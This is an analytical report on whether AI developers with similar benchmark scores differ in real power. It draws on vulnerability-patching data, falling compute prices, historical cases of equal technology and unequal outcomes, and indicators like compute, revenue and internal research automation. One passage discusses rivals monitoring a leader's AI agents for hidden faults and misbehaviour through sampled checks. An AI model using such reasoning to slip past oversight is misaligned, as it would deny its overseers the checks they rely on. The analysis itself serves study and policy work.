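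Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies in June that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities in friendly hands any longer. There is much less agreement about the harm so far. By September, Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in attacks that used previously unknown flaws, and guessed that criminals do well enough with flaws that are years old. A month later, after a wave of critical flaws became public, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the risks had started to materialize. Most of that evidence concerned newly disclosed flaws and overworked security teams, not a measured rise in damage. Attackers also need a motive and a way to profit, as well as the ability to attack.

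### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The months before followers catch up give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic tried to use that time with Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave about 50 partners early access to its Mythos Preview model. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's count of the entries on November 2:

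| Status in the ledger | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate or withdrawn | 2,073 |

Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked "fixed." Anthropic's models had found about 30,000 other possible flaws that were not in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result a staggering failure and notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months.

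That judgment is too harsh, since Anthropic (2026) says maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, or about one in eight. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger, and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. More importantly, VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. A long list of unfixed flaws may therefore be less alarming than it looks, though flaws that attackers ignore today could become worth using when attacks get cheaper.

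Even with the higher count, most of the reported flaws were still open after seven months, by which time open-weight models had roughly caught up with the models first used in the search. The delay came mostly from people. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had been able to review only about 6,000. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Many reports are also wrong or trivial. Poireault reports that the maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports, found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability, and confirmed six as low in severity.

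Organizations that control their own code did much better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was weaker but publicly available, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in seven months of receiving reports from Anthropic's models, including its strongest. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code without going through volunteers.

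A software fix doesn't protect people until it reaches their computers, and once it is public, it can show attackers the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay in six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A company that can update hundreds of millions of devices overnight can shorten the delay, while a developer with a better model but no software on those devices can only report the flaw to someone who can update them.

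Defenders also have to be thorough in a way that attackers don't. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one:

| Flaws fixed | Chance that the attacker finds one still open |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 40% |
| 99 | 5% |

Fixing half the flaws hardly helps the defender, and fixing 90% still leaves the attacker a good chance. So attacking is closer to a threshold effect, while defending depends on how much work people and agents can do and how many machines they can reach. A follower with the same model as a leader could nearly match it at attacking but remain far behind at defending.

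AI could also reduce the work of fixing flaws. If agents learn to write and test fixes that maintainers can trust without checking, defenders would gain more than attackers, because defenders have more work to do. The leader could then use its extra copies for defense, though it would still need permission to change other people's software.

### Falling prices

Each level of ability also gets cheaper with time. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later,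 GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Suppose a job costs $1 million in computing today and its price falls at that rate. The table shows how many such jobs three organizations with fixed budgets could pay for:

| Budget | Today, at $1 million each | After one year, at $77,000 | After two years, at $5,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, $100 million | 100 | 1,300 | 16,900 |
| Follower, $10 million | 10 | 130 | 1,690 |
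| Small group, $50,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The leader can always afford ten times as many jobs as the follower, so falling prices don't change the balance between them in ordinary work. But the small group goes from being able to afford no jobs to being able to afford several. If the job costs *C* and the group has a budget of *B*, it can afford its first one after ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln 13 years, or about 14 months in this example. If one success is enough to do serious harm, falling prices have changed the group's position far more than the leader's.

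The rate is uncertain, especially for hacking, which was not among the five benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of about 24-fold a year for one mathematics test and threefold for another. At a little over threefold a year, the group would wait about two and a half years. The group also needs a supplier that will allow the job, or a model it can run itself. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best models by a year or less.

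Tabarrok (2026), by contrast, argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a competitive threat to leading developers than they seem, because those developers' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance. Small groups can still be dangerous, because the number of people able to cause harm can grow even if leading developers keep their customers.

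### What a follower could deter or prevent

Threshold effects probably give followers some protection. A government with a capable open-weight model could threaten to disrupt a stronger country's companies if that country attacked first. The leader may also have more to lose, since it has more data centers, customers and software to target. This could discourage an open attack even if retaliation would be uncertain.

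The same threat is much less useful against anything short of an attack. Suppose a leading developer is taking over the market for legal work or quickly automating its own research. A rival government that responded with a cyberattack would risk retaliation from a stronger opponent, and might delay the developer by only a few weeks. To restrain the developer, the rival would need something it could keep using, such as control over chips, customers, or laws the developer has to obey.

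Followers have a similar problem if they want to check whether a leader's AI systems are misbehaving. A few copies of a rival model might be enough to find a hidden fault in a program the leader's agents wrote, which is again a threshold effect, but checking everything those agents do takes far more copies. If checking work requires 5% of the computing power needed to do it, a follower with a tenth of the leader's machines would have to use half of them for checking. If it checked a random 1% of the agents' actions instead, it would have a 63% chance of catching something they did 100 times, but only a 1% chance of catching something they did once. The follower would also need access to the agents' records, and someone with authority over the leader would have to act on what the follower found.

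Protecting other people is harder still. A threat to retaliate on someone else's behalf is less believable, which is partly why France built its own bomb instead of relying on the United States to risk a nuclear attack on New York to defend Paris. Retaliation also wouldn't help a hospital whose attacker stays anonymous. The hospital needs somebody to find the flaws in its systems, install the fixes without interrupting care, and do it again the next month. A follower with an excellent model and a few hundred machines could attack one hospital but could not maintain the software of ten thousand hospitals.

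## Historical cases of equal technology and unequal power

Companies and countries have often had much the same technology as a rival and done far worse with it. We can't infer how often this happens from a few famous cases, but we can use them to see what else the winners had, how long the losers would have needed to get it, and when equal technology was enough.

### Who profits from an easily copied invention

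In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece proposed a theory of why inventors often lose to imitators. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, starts with how hard an invention is to copy. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, but anyone who reads about the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning, can use it. An inventor with strong protection against copying has time to build or buy whatever else it needs. But most inventors have weak protection, because rivals can often design around a patent.

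An inventor also needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales channels and repair services. Some are easy to hire. A factory that makes running shoes needs little more than new molds to make a different shoe. Others are useful mainly for one product, like the repair shops Mazda needed when it introduced cars with a rotary engine. Companies hesitate to build assets like these for someone else's invention, because they lose their investment if the invention fails. If a few companies already own the necessary assets and anyone can copy the invention, those companies can take most of the profit.

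Assets such as large-scale production and distribution matter less in an industry's early years, when companies are still trying out different designs and producing in small numbers. Once buyers settle on one design, competition shifts to price, and these assets become decisive. Benchmark parity may be a sign that AI is reaching this stage, though a new kind of model could restart the competition over design.

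### EMI and the CT scanner

EMI, a British company best known for its records, launched the first commercial CT scanner in 1972. A CT scanner passes x-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into an image of a single slice. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973. Mitchell (1991), in *Playing leap-frog with Elephants*, gives the American market shares for the first five years:

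| Year | EMI | Technicare | General Electric | Others | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 100% | – | – | – | $7 million |
| 1974 | 98% | – | – | 2% | $20 million |
| 1975 | 71% | 11% | 1% | 17% | $80 million |
| 1976 | 37% | 46% | 3% | 14% | $160 million |
| 1977 | 41% | 20% | 17% | 22% | $360 million |

Technicare, an American maker of medical imaging equipment, regained the lead in 1978, but General Electric (GE) soon overtook it. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner. That same year, the struggling company accepted a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries. EMI stopped making scanners in 1980, according to Grace's Guide, and GE acquired the business.

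Rivals could take a scanner apart and copy its main features, and most ignored EMI's patents. They found it much harder to copy the support hospitals needed, including training and quick repairs. EMI had only five sales and service staff in the United States at the end of 1974. GE had sold x-ray machines since the 1890s and had the country's largest direct sales network for them. Some hospitals bought nearly all their equipment from GE. By late 1977 several new scanner makers had left the market and left their customers with machines nobody could fix, so hospitals became wary of newcomers.

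EMI was also short of factories, and its backlog of orders soon exceeded a year. In Japan it licensed production to its distributor, Toshiba, which used the design to develop its own scanner. Teece thinks EMI should have found a partner such as Siemens to provide training and service, though he warns that a partner can become a competitor.

Missing assets are only part of the explanation, because EMI's rivals also had better machines for some of this time. According to JIRA's *Development of the EMI.7070 and Beyond*, EMI's scanners in 1976 took 18 seconds per scan. GE's new design took about five. EMI's British engineers wanted to improve the old design while its American engineers worked on a faster one. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* also blames distracted managers, who were buying a restaurant chain and the Blackpool Tower.

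Money and experience did not guarantee success either. The drug company Pfizer entered the market and soon fell behind, and Searle, a leader in another kind of medical imaging, gave up in 1978. But GE's assets let it win even though it started taking orders three years after EMI. EMI never matched GE in sales and service.

### How IBM lost the PC

IBM's personal computer first supported Teece's theory and later showed its limits. When IBM released the PC in 1981, neither its design nor its parts were advanced, but by the end of 1984 the company had shipped more than 500,000. Teece thought IBM might have beaten Apple for good. IBM had a trusted name, a huge sales force and far more money than the startups that had pioneered personal computers.

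Those assets didn't protect IBM from companies that sold nearly identical machines. IBM had bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, and both could sell the same products to anyone else. Compaq, founded in 1982, made computers that ran the same programs. In 1986 it released a PC with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did, and by the mid-1990s it was selling more PCs than IBM. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

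IBM's advantage lasted about a decade and ended because its rivals could buy whatever they lacked. Dealers agreed to sell the rivals' machines, and customers no longer needed IBM's name to trust a PC. Much of the profit went to Intel and Microsoft, which owned the parts hardest to replace. Teece was right that complementary assets matter, but the company with the most assets may not own the ones that turn out to be scarce.

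### French and German tanks in 1940

In May 1940, France and Germany each had about 2,400 tanks on the western front (Doughty, *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*). *A Clash of Military Cultures* (Corum, 1994) says French tanks of the 1930s had the most sophisticated steering of the time, but that the Germans matched the general level of French tank technology. Germany still defeated France in about six weeks.

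The Germans concentrated their tanks in ten armored divisions and grouped most of these into larger formations that could break through at one point and keep going. France scattered its three armored divisions, three mechanized divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies, and they went into battle piecemeal.

Every German tank had a radio, but only the heavy French ones did, so German commanders could redirect a moving force much more easily. Between 1923 and 1939, France spent 0.15% of its military budget on communications equipment. French commanders planned to advance about five kilometers at a time behind heavy artillery fire, then stop while the guns moved forward. They saw little need for radios at that pace. Fitting radios to every French tank would therefore have achieved little unless the army had also changed how it planned to fight.

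Some French officers saw the need for change. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, called for a separate armored force of 100,000 professional soldiers. But many French politicians believed in an army of citizens and feared that professionals might start a war or turn against the republic. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, called the idea a "menace to peace." Doughty argues that the dispute about professional soldiers prevented a proper debate about tanks.

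The two sides were less equal in the air. Corum estimates that the French air force was about three years behind the German one in developing and deploying aircraft, and the Germans had more planes. We therefore can't tell how much of the German victory came from how Germany organized its tanks. France had six years to reorganize its army after de Gaulle's proposal, but only weeks once the fighting began.

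France led in tank production in the First World War, building 4,300 while Germany built only 20 of the few dozen it used. After losing, Germany had about 500 officers study the war's lessons. The French based their plans on the methods that had worked for them in 1918. Their experience was valuable, but it prepared them for a slower war than the one Germany fought in 1940.

### The spread of aircraft carriers

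The political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* presents a general theory of why some armed forces adopt a new way of fighting and others don't, which Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* summarizes. In this theory, an innovation requires both money and organizational capital, meaning the ability to change training, doctrine and careers. Horowitz expects a military to have more of this ability if it defines its job broadly, spends on experiments, and has recently lost a major war or been through a change of regime.

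Expensive innovations favor countries that are already rich. Innovations that require a lot of reorganization spread slowly, so the first country to master one keeps its advantage for longer. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganization. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require less reorganization, which helps explain why a small arsenal can deter a large one. Suicide terrorism is cheap but hard for many existing groups to adopt.

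Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) explains that the Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships and at first saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and American navies turned carriers into mobile airfields that could attack on their own. All three navies had carriers, but Britain had lost its lead by the Second World War. Much of the Royal Navy's skill, like the French army's, was in a kind of warfare that was becoming less important.

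Japan and the United States both knew how to use aircraft carriers when they went to war in 1941. *Passing the Baton* describes the American navy as far from dominant in carrier warfare just before the war. By the summer of 1945, its carrier fleet was larger than all others combined, and it has remained so. Japan's early skill couldn't make up for the much greater latent power of the United States, which had more shipyards, fuel and people to train as pilots, and nearly four years to mobilize them.

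The *Book Review* objects that Horowitz never clearly defines organizational capacity. If we infer that a navy had this capacity because it adopted carriers successfully, we can't then use the capacity to explain the success. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a developer with an excellent model fails to win customers, that doesn't prove it was bad at integration. We would need separate evidence, such as how long it took to connect its agents to customers' systems.

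### Which countries rise

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in most industries and keep improving. Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it uses such a technology than on whether it dominates the most important new industries, which is the usual explanation. He argues that widespread use depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists.

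His main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, review:

| Period | Leader in prominent new industries | Country that gained most | What it spread widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain | Britain | Machinery, with help from engineering associations and evening lectures for mechanics |
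| Second, late 19th century | Germany, in chemicals | United States | Machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes |
| Third, late 20th century | Japan, in consumer electronics | United States | Computers, with help from university courses in computer science |

The first case is the weakest test, because Britain led in new industries as well as in spreading machinery. Ding said on the think tank ECIPE's podcast (2025) that he claims to explain only how technology contributed to Britain's rise, not the whole rise. The Japanese case is more informative, because under the usual explanation Japan should have overtaken the United States. Instead, American productivity surged in the 1990s as computers spread through the economy. Ding also compares a larger group of countries and finds support for a link between software engineering training and the spread of computers.

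These differences lasted for decades. A follower could close such a gap by training more engineers and persuading thousands of businesses to change how they worked, but the benefits might take a generation to appear.

The main criticism of Ding's theory is that it is easier to apply in hindsight. Daniel Drezner points out that nobody can be sure in advance which inventions will become general-purpose technologies, and that Ding says little about the political fights over adopting them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want him to specify beforehand which schools and institutions are effective, rather than infer this from the results.

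David Kang instead explains Japan's case by its much smaller population. Japan would have needed far higher output per person than the United States to match the American economy, however well it used computers. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71% of the size of the American economy in the early 1990s, so the challenge was real. That is a fair answer to the claim that Japan was never a rival, but Kang's point could still explain why it didn't catch up.

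Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because its software skills and business use of computing are more advanced. Graylin also thinks deployment will decide the contest, but suspects China is doing it better. Their disagreement supports Drezner's complaint, since they agree that adoption matters but predict opposite winners.

### When equal technology was enough

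The gaps in these cases lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Case | How long the gap lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| EMI behind GE in sales and service | From GE's first scanner orders in 1976 to 1980 | EMI left the business |
| PC makers behind IBM in reputation and sales | About a decade | Suppliers and dealers worked with IBM's rivals |
| French tanks behind German ones in organization | Several years before the war, then six weeks of fighting | France's defeat |
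| Other navies behind the American one in carriers | Since the Second World War | Nothing so far |

Followers with equal technology gained equal power most easily when they could buy what they lacked from suppliers that would sell to anyone. Compaq, for example, could buy processors from Intel. EMI lacked the trust that radiologists had in GE, which no supplier could sell it. AI developers can rent computing power, but they also need a bank's permission for their agents to move money, which they can't buy.

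A follower also needs enough time before the contest is decided. The United States had time to build carriers after the war began, but France did not have time to reorganize its tanks. In AI, a follower can safely take two years to build data centers if the leader's advantage is customers who may later switch, but not if the leader will use those two years to do something irreversible.

Parity is also worth more when people can use the technology without much reorganization. Programmers can switch agents almost at once, but running a hospital or an army with AI requires much more reorganization, so the developer that starts first may stay ahead longer.

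A leader's assets can lose their value when people start using the technology in a new way. Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue once businesses began paying heavily for programming agents, despite ChatGPT's enormous audience. A follower with an equal model may do best to look for a new use where the leader's existing assets are of little help.

### Why AI may be different

EMI had to build every scanner, but an AI developer can copy a finished model almost instantly. Each copy still needs chips to run, so a shortage of computing power can hold back a follower as a shortage of factories held back EMI.

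Horowitz set out two possibilities in 2018. If commercial AI was also suitable for military use, it would spread quickly and the first countries to adopt it would soon lose their lead. If the best systems needed more computing power than most countries could afford, rich countries would extend their lead. Both now seem partly true, since models spread within months while access to computing power remains very unequal. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz still expects AI's general usefulness to limit first-mover advantages in most areas, though armed forces may need to reorganize to use it well.

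AI systems might also do much of the work needed to adopt them. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could be unique among general-purpose technologies because it replaces workers and can drive its own spread. An agent could connect itself to a company's databases, rewrite old software and train the staff. If this work took human engineers six months and agents two weeks, and the company's security review took another three months, using agents would cut the total from nine months to three and a half. Faster agents could save at most another two weeks unless the company also shortened its review.

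Such agents would help a follower enter new markets without first training thousands of engineers, which was the slow step in Ding's cases. But the leader could use them too, and with more computing power it could serve more customers at once. The follower would gain most if it had equal agents and was delayed mainly by a shortage of skilled people, and least if it was delayed by a shortage of chips or by customers who didn't trust it.

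AI can also help develop its own successors, which a CT scanner could not do. GE could study EMI's machine while EMI's engineers worked on the next one at a human pace. By the time a follower matches a leading AI developer's released model, the leader may already have used that model to help build a much stronger one.

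## Measures of real-world power

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. They also can't measure how many copies of a model a developer runs, or what its customers let those copies do. Other figures cover some of this, but most are published irregularly and many come from the companies themselves.

### Eight indicators

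| Indicator | What it captures | Who publishes it, and how often | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference capacity | How many copies a developer could run | Epoch AI estimates total computing power for five American developers, most recently in September 2026 | The total includes research and training |
| Tokens served | How much text the models produce | Developers, occasionally; OpenRouter weekly, for its own marketplace | A cheap model's token counts as much as the best model's |
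| Revenue | What customers will pay | Anthropic in its stock market filings; OpenAI's figures often come through the press | It ignores costs, and annual rates extrapolate from a short period |
| Active users | How many people a developer can reach | Companies, when they choose; outside firms estimate app use | One question a month can count as much as a full day's work with an agent |
| Share of business spending | Which developers companies choose | Ramp monthly, by number of paying firms; Menlo Ventures occasionally, by amount | Narrow samples, and some publishers have a stake in the result |
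| Hours of work done by agents | How much agents run | OpenAI in September and November 2026, for its own researchers | An hour of failure counts as much as an hour of success |
| Use in the developer's own research | How far models help to build their successors | OpenAI and Anthropic, on no fixed schedule | Each company has its own definitions, and models do some of the grading |
| Government access | Which sensitive systems a model may work in | Officials, courts and reporters, on no schedule | Access doesn't show use, and secret projects are missing |

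Estimates of computing power are the most careful, but even these have gaps. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic exclude machines that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models, and Epoch AI thinks that counting those machines would raise each total by roughly 25%.

Developers can also redirect computing capacity easily, so their current use of it is a poor guide to what they could do with it. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to them in one kind of training fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

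Token counts can grow much faster than useful work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. It rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. OpenAI's research surely did not speed up 56-fold, since staff were switching from chatbots to agents, which use far more tokens on each job.

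### OpenAI's measures of its own research

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, dated November 18, 2026, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how a developer uses its own models. It covers inputs, such as researchers' use of agents, and outputs, such as code changed and experiments run.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

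Agents may have done less than 46% of the research, because researchers may not have given them every task. Suppose a researcher has 40 tasks of this length and gives ten of them to agents. At a 46% success rate, the agents complete four or five tasks, about 12% of the total.

The rate can also rise without any improvement in the models. If agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, a researcher who delegates equal numbers of each will see a success rate of 50%. If the researcher learns to delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate will rise to 68%. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so better delegation may explain part of the gain. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved, in which case the figures understate the progress.

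The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that this usage has been doubling about every month. At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 annually. These amounts are based on customer prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. Agents also ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Both measures track inputs to research, so wasted work raises them as much as useful work does.

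OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to use the best agents for three months. Surveys like this are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized the small sample and question framing of one that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers on this subject. In interviews, OpenAI's staff were less positive and complained about the agents' research judgment.

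A more useful measure would be how much this activity speeds up model improvement. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

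By Anthropic's own measure of internal use, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provides some of the ratings. This 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they can't be used to judge which company gets more help from its models.

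Two developers at benchmark parity could still differ widely in how much AI they use internally. Giving 1,000 researchers $2,400 of AI a day would take $600 million of computing capacity a year at list prices, and a follower short of chips would have to divert much of that capacity from its customers.

### Six developers compared

The next table gives the latest figures for six developers, many of them from earlier sections. A dash means no reliable recent figure is available. The scores come from three indexes, so only scores from the same index can be compared.

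| Developer | Benchmark standing | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Users of its assistant | Annualized revenue | American businesses paying it (Ramp) | US military networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 174 on Epoch's index, 65 on Artificial Analysis' (Nov. 2026) | 1.19 million | 245 million monthly (May 2026) | $81 billion (Oct. 2026) | 43.8% (Aug. 2026) | Removed by Oct. 2026 |
| OpenAI | 169 on Epoch's (Nov. 2026) | 1.74 million | 1.2 billion weekly (Dec. 2026) | Over $40 billion (Aug. 2026) | 39.8% (Aug. 2026) | Maven and GenAI.mil |
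| Google | 166 on Epoch's (Oct. 2026) | 1.58 million | 1 billion monthly (Oct. 2026) | – | 4.5% (Jan. 2026) | GenAI.mil; classified tests in June 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | 59 on Artificial Analysis' (Aug. 2026) | 0.62 million | – | – | – | Maven and GenAI.mil |
| Meta | 44 on Artificial Analysis' (Nov. 2026) | 1.00 million | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | – | – | – |
| Moonshot | 93 days behind the best closed model on Raschka's (Dec. 2026) | – | – | – | – | – |

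The top three developers on Epoch's index are only 8 points apart, but their order changes from column to column. Anthropic leads in score and revenue, but it was third in computing power at the end of 2025, has far fewer users than OpenAI or Google, and has lost its place on military networks. OpenAI leads in users and probably led in computing power when Epoch made its estimates.

The ranking of AI developers by revenue can change quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in the year to August, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite starting 2026 at $9 billion.

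The figures for computing power are a year old, and Anthropic has been catching up. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent that much about every four days.

Moonshot's row is almost empty, although its model is only about three months behind the best. The closest figure we have for its revenue is Epoch AI's estimate that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. In August, the two American companies were earning revenue at a combined annual rate of about $105 billion. If the ratio also held then, the six Chinese companies were earning around $10 billion a year. We don't know how much of that went to Moonshot.

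### Meta's low score and large resources

Meta has the largest mismatch between score and resources. Its Muse Wonder scored 44 on Artificial Analysis' index, 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though this score doesn't cover another version, Muse Wonder Full. Yet at the end of 2025 Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, which was more than OpenAI used in total.

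Meta used many of those chips to select posts and advertisements. But by Epoch's central estimates, its AI laboratory had more than 80% as much computing power as Anthropic, and the estimates are uncertain enough that it may have had more. A shortage of computing power is therefore an unlikely explanation for the score.

Timing is a better explanation. Meta made its laboratory a priority only in late 2025, when it used enormous pay packages to hire top researchers and began signing large deals to rent more chips. A new team needs time to turn those resources into a leading model. If timing is the main reason, Meta's score should rise over the next year or two.

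The score also leaves out the AI that currently gives Meta most of its influence, because tests of language models don't cover the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Those systems are large transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and Epoch AI calls them very effective at boosting engagement.

Moonshot has the opposite mismatch, with a strong model and few machines. Meta's weakness is probably quicker to fix. Meta could probably raise its score by downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro, if the license and politics allowed, but Moonshot has no similarly quick way to get data centers and billions of users like Meta's. In the meantime, Meta's agents will fail at some jobs that Claude can do. Meta also can't make people use its agents, and only a tiny part of its audience used the Muse agent in the first weeks.

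### Gross and net power

Adding all these indicators together and ranking developers by the total may be misleading. Scholars who have measured the power of countries this way have had poor results. The Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, averages a country's share of the world's population, city dwellers, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* finds that the index either underestimates the United States or overestimates China and the Soviet Union.

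In 2018 the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that measures of national power go wrong when they count gross rather than net resources. Gross resources are everything a country has, and net resources are what remains after it meets its own needs, such as feeding its people and keeping order. In the mid-19th century China had a larger economy than Britain, but most of its output went to keeping a huge population alive, and it lost two wars to Britain.

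Beckley multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person as a rough measure of its net resources. If two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, but one has a billion people and the other has 250 million, the second scores four times as high because it produces four times as much per person. *Correspondence* (Pomeroy and Beckley, 2019), published a year after Beckley's formula in the same journal, discusses how to measure power.

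Other commitments also reduce the resources available to AI developers. Google's AI laboratory used only about a third of the computing power that Google owned at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its computing power to answer users.

What to subtract from a developer's total computing depends on the question. Computing used to serve customers should be subtracted when estimating how much the developer can put into research this month, but counted when estimating what it can afford next year, because serving customers brings in revenue.

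Anthropic's accounts show how much this choice matters. The company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), leaving $7.1 billion for everything else. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter, so other costs came to about $30 billion. Some of these may be non-cash charges, in which case the loss makes Anthropic look weaker than it is. Its future obligations exceed the headline total of $895.4 billion, which excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in payments for computing.

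A combined index would also depend heavily on which indicators it included. Suppose we compare OpenAI and Anthropic on computing power, revenue and users, giving the leader in each category 1 point and the other company a proportional share. Using revenue from around August and Sensor Tower's estimates of users, the result is:

- OpenAI gets 1 for computing power, 0.62 for revenue and 1 for users, an average of 0.87.
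- Anthropic gets 0.68, 1 and 0.22, an average of 0.64.

OpenAI leads by a wide margin when users are included. Without them, Anthropic leads by 0.84 to 0.81. There is good reason to include users when studying political persuasion, and to leave them out when studying automated research.

Computing power, tokens and revenue overlap, since chips produce the tokens that customers pay for. An index that included all three would count much of the same success three times. Averaging the measures would also let strength in one area make up for a complete lack in another, even though a developer with a million chips still can't move money at a bank that has refused its agents access.

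### Disclosures that would help most

The most useful disclosure would be how each developer divides its computing power among research, training and serving customers, reported for the same date every quarter. This would replace much of the guesswork about Google and Meta and make it easier to estimate how much capacity each developer could redirect. OpenAI has already disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers at the end of each of three years, so companies can publish some of this information without obvious harm.

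Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, consider the distribution of computing power and the capital share among the easier things for companies to track. The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to things like computing instead of staff. Outsiders can't yet calculate it for most developers. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* covers only Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

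Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would show how fast companies are automating research but hide a growing gap between a leader and its followers, so a regulator worried about one developer dominating the rest would need figures for each company.

Companies also need a shared definition of internal use. One possibility is the share of all research work that agents finish without help, weighted by the hours a person would need to do it. Outside reviewers could check a sample of the tasks. OpenAI says that developers should have to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself, and this measure would fit well in that tracking.

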